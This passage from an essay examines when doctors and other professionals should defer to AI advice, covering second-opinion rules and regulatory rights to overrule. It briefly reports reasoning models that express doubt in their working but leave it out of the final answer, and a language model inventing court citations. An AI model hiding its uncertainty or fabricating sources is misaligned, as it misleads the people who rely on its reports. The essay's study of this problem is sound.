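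Their argument is more persuasive about unusual patients. A haematologist who knows that the kidneys help to clear apixaban can work out that failing kidneys will leave more of it in the blood, even if nobody has run a trial on such patients. A system that has only found correlations among patients with healthy kidneys has no basis for predicting this. That is a serious problem for a program that calculates risks from records, but less clearly a problem for a language model, which may have learned the explanation from pharmacology textbooks and be able to apply it.

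### When to withhold deference

Lange proposes that a user should normally defer to a system that has earned the status of an authority, but should withhold or reconsider in four situations:

- The question falls outside the field in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A human expert or another AI system of similar reliability disagrees.
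- The user has a reason of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange presents this as a total evidence view, because the user's own reasons can still affect the outcome. But a user in none of these situations simply defers, as she would under preemption. In practice the proposal is close to the German principle of trust, under which a specialist may rely on a colleague unless something looks wrong.

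Suppose the family doctor asks a well-tested system about a patient but leaves out that the patient's creatinine clearance is 20. Two of Lange's exceptions apply. No one has tested the two-day schedule on patients like this one, and the doctor has a result on her screen that the system lacks. She will still rely on the answer unless she knows that the result matters. The system's developers could help by stating with every answer which patients the answer applies to, just as the haematologist could have said "as long as her clearance is at least 25".

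She would struggle to apply the other two exceptions herself. Detecting bias or recurring errors takes records from many patients, so a hospital or regulator would have to look for them. To find out whether an equally reliable expert disagrees, she would have to phone the haematologist, which would leave her with little need for the system.

Lange thinks users of AI systems miss reasons to withhold deference because the systems don't show human signs of failure, such as hesitation and self-doubt. This is too sweeping for language models, which can express doubt in words. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working but left it out of the final answer. Human hesitation is also an imperfect sign, since it means little to someone who doesn't know the speaker. But a family doctor might notice if a haematologist contradicted himself or mixed up two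 drugs, whereas a language model can be wrong in fluent prose.

Another worry is that professionals who defer to machines will lose their skills. Lange believes that looking out for the four exceptions would keep them in practice. But checking a hundred answers for warning signs gives a doctor practice at checking and much less at working out answers herself, and without that skill she may miss a subtle mistake.

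By Lange's standards, few current AI systems deserve deference. A system would need a sustained record of accuracy in its field, continuing checks on its reliability, and a way for users to tell when it is likely to fail. Lange thinks that some narrow systems for reading medical images come close to meeting these standards. A general chatbot that answers questions about apixaban falls far short of them.

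### When the doctor and the system disagree

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) discuss an imaginary case that resembles the family doctor's. A 75-year-old comes to hospital short of breath, and a scan shows a small clot in the lung. The patient has kidney disease and has bled from the gut before, so an anticoagulant could be dangerous. A system called PE-TER, which performs about as well as doctors and has been in routine use for over five years, recommends a full dose. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would withhold the anticoagulant and monitor the patient closely. The guidelines allow either option.

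Pozzi and colleagues cite Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens, who consider it reasonable for a doctor like Parker to defer to an equally confident system, because the system has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. But Parker has information that PE-TER lacks. The patient looks stable and is afraid of anticoagulants after a bad experience with them. Pozzi and colleagues imagine that PE-TER based its recommendation on what worked for stable and otherwise healthy patients. If so, it compared someone who has bled before with the wrong group, and Lange would also let Parker decline to defer.

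Letting Parker overrule the system whenever she likes can also be dangerous. In 2015, staff at Alton Towers, an English theme park, overruled a computerised safety system on the Smiler rollercoaster, and five people were seriously injured in the crash that followed. Pozzi and colleagues use this example because they know of hardly any research on patients harmed when a doctor wrongly overruled an AI system. Such cases may be rare, or nobody may have looked for them.

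Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose a compromise in which a doctor must get a second opinion from another doctor if an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts her initial diagnosis. They argue that two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility for the decision, which a doctor and a machine can't do.

Pozzi and colleagues extend this rule to decisions about treatment and object that a second opinion takes time, which a patient with a clot in the lung may not have. The second doctor might also recommend a third treatment, such as a drug to dissolve the clot, or the two doctors may agree with each other but not with PE-TER. The first objection justifies only an exception for emergencies, and the others apply to any second opinion.

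Their most serious objection is that the rule does nothing when the doctor and the system agree, even though both may be wrong. They cite Rosenbacke and colleagues (2025), who call this "false confirmation" and warn that it can make a doctor more certain of a mistake.

How often a doctor and an AI system make the same mistake depends on whether the doctor has made up her own mind. Suppose that each gets 80 out of 100 yes-or-no diagnoses right, and that they judge independently. The system will contradict 16 of the doctor's 20 mistakes. Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, a second doctor will look at those 16, and only four will go unreviewed. Suppose instead that she sees the system's answer first and adopts it half the time. She still makes 20 mistakes, but the system contradicts only eight of them, and 12 go unreviewed. The rule therefore works much better if the doctor commits to a diagnosis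 before she sees the system's.

Pozzi and colleagues would rather ask what Parker and PE-TER disagree about. If Parker has evidence that PE-TER lacks, she should take it into account. If both have the same evidence, but PE-TER gives more weight to preventing another clot and Parker to preventing a bleed, they disagree about which risk to run. Neither the system's record nor Parker's experience can settle that, and the patient's view of the two risks matters more.

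They also suggest that Parker might respond to PE-TER's advice by giving a short course of anticoagulants, between the full dose and nothing. This could be right if the advice has made her think the clot is more dangerous than she first thought. But a treatment is not safer just because it lies between two recommendations. If the clot is harmless, even a short course exposes the patient to a risk of bleeding for no benefit, and if it is dangerous, a short course may not be enough.

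### Who can answer for the advice

Patients disagree about whether a machine can give a second opinion. Maris, Koçar and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, interviewed 24 people with heart conditions in the Netherlands and Germany about a system that would help decide who needs an implanted defibrillator. One patient said that a second opinion has to come from another person who looks at the data, such as a doctor or scientist. He thought the system's output was "just data", like the readings from a heart monitor or a blood test. Maris and colleagues take him to mean that only a second human doctor could bear the moral responsibility of a second opinion, though he did not say this in the quoted passage.

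Other patients were happy to call it a second opinion. One woman, who had come to doubt whether she had needed some of her treatments, wanted a system "to counter the doctor's convictions a little bit". But all the patients wanted the cardiologist to make the final decision, and several said the patient should share in it. They were considering imaginary scenarios and had volunteered through patient organisations and heart foundations, so other patients might feel differently.

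The man who rejected the idea was partly right. A blood test can reveal a doctor's mistake without being responsible for anything, so an AI system could do that part of a second doctor's job. But it can't answer for its advice. If the haematologist's plan leads to a bleed, the family doctor can ask him why he recommended it, and he may feel he owes her and the patient an explanation, even where the law would not let the patient sue him.

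Doctors and midwives seem to expect to carry this responsibility alone. *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance* (Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou, 2024) reports interviews with eight obstetricians and five midwives in England about a planned system for interpreting a baby's heartbeat during labour. Many said final responsibility should stay with them, however accurate the system was. One obstetrician said that in court "you can't say, 'Oh the computer told me it's okay.'"

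A professional who knows this has a good reason to check a system's output. But she also has to consider what will happen if she overrules it and is wrong. Pozzi and colleagues quote Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, who suggest that a doctor's know-how might excuse her for departing from the advice of a superior system. If hospitals came to see overruling a system as needing an excuse, a doctor could protect herself by following it even when she had doubts.

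### What the rules require

Most official guidance on medical AI calls for a person to be able to overrule the system, and Pozzi and colleagues quote several examples. The American Medical Association's 2024 principles say that medical decisions should, with few exceptions, involve a person who can intervene or override an AI model's output. FUTURE-AI, an international guideline published in 2025, recommends arrangements that let people check for biases and errors and overrule predictions "when necessary". Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output, once the Act's duties for such systems apply.

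Pozzi and colleagues rightly complain that this guidance doesn't specify when overruling is necessary. But their own advice against a standard procedure for disagreements leaves Dr Parker with almost as much discretion as the guidelines do.

The power to overrule may also protect patients less than it seems. Everyone in the film quiz was free to ignore the model or decline the question, but they seldom declined when the model's answers were available. Giving doctors time to form their own view before seeing the model's answer, and requiring them to record it, might protect patients better than a right to overrule that doctors seldom think of using.

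The American rules for auditors suggest what more detailed guidance could look like. Under those rules, an auditor looks into a specialist's competence and independence. Someone choosing an AI system for a hospital could similarly ask who tested it, on which patients, and whether its maker profits from particular recommendations. The hospital could answer these questions once for all its doctors, but only the doctor treating a patient can tell whether the system's recommendation fits the rest of the evidence.

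Lawyers who follow a language model can't count on the protection that the American rules give to a junior who follows a supervisor on an arguable question, because a language model is not a supervisory lawyer. Whether the court decisions that the lawyers cited in *Mata v. Avianca* existed was also not an arguable question.

They could also have found out easily. A check is worth making when

q × L > c

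where q is the chance that it will reveal an error, L is the loss it would prevent and c is what the check costs. If looking up a decision takes two minutes, and citing an invented one would cost the lawyer at least ten hours of work to put right, she should look it up whenever more than one citation in 300 is likely to be false.

The family doctor can apply the same test to different parts of a system's answer. She can look up her patient's kidney function in a few seconds, so she has no excuse for leaving it to the system. She can't measure for herself how often patients bleed after pausing apixaban for two days, because that took a study of thousands of people, but she can check whether the system's figure comes from such a study.
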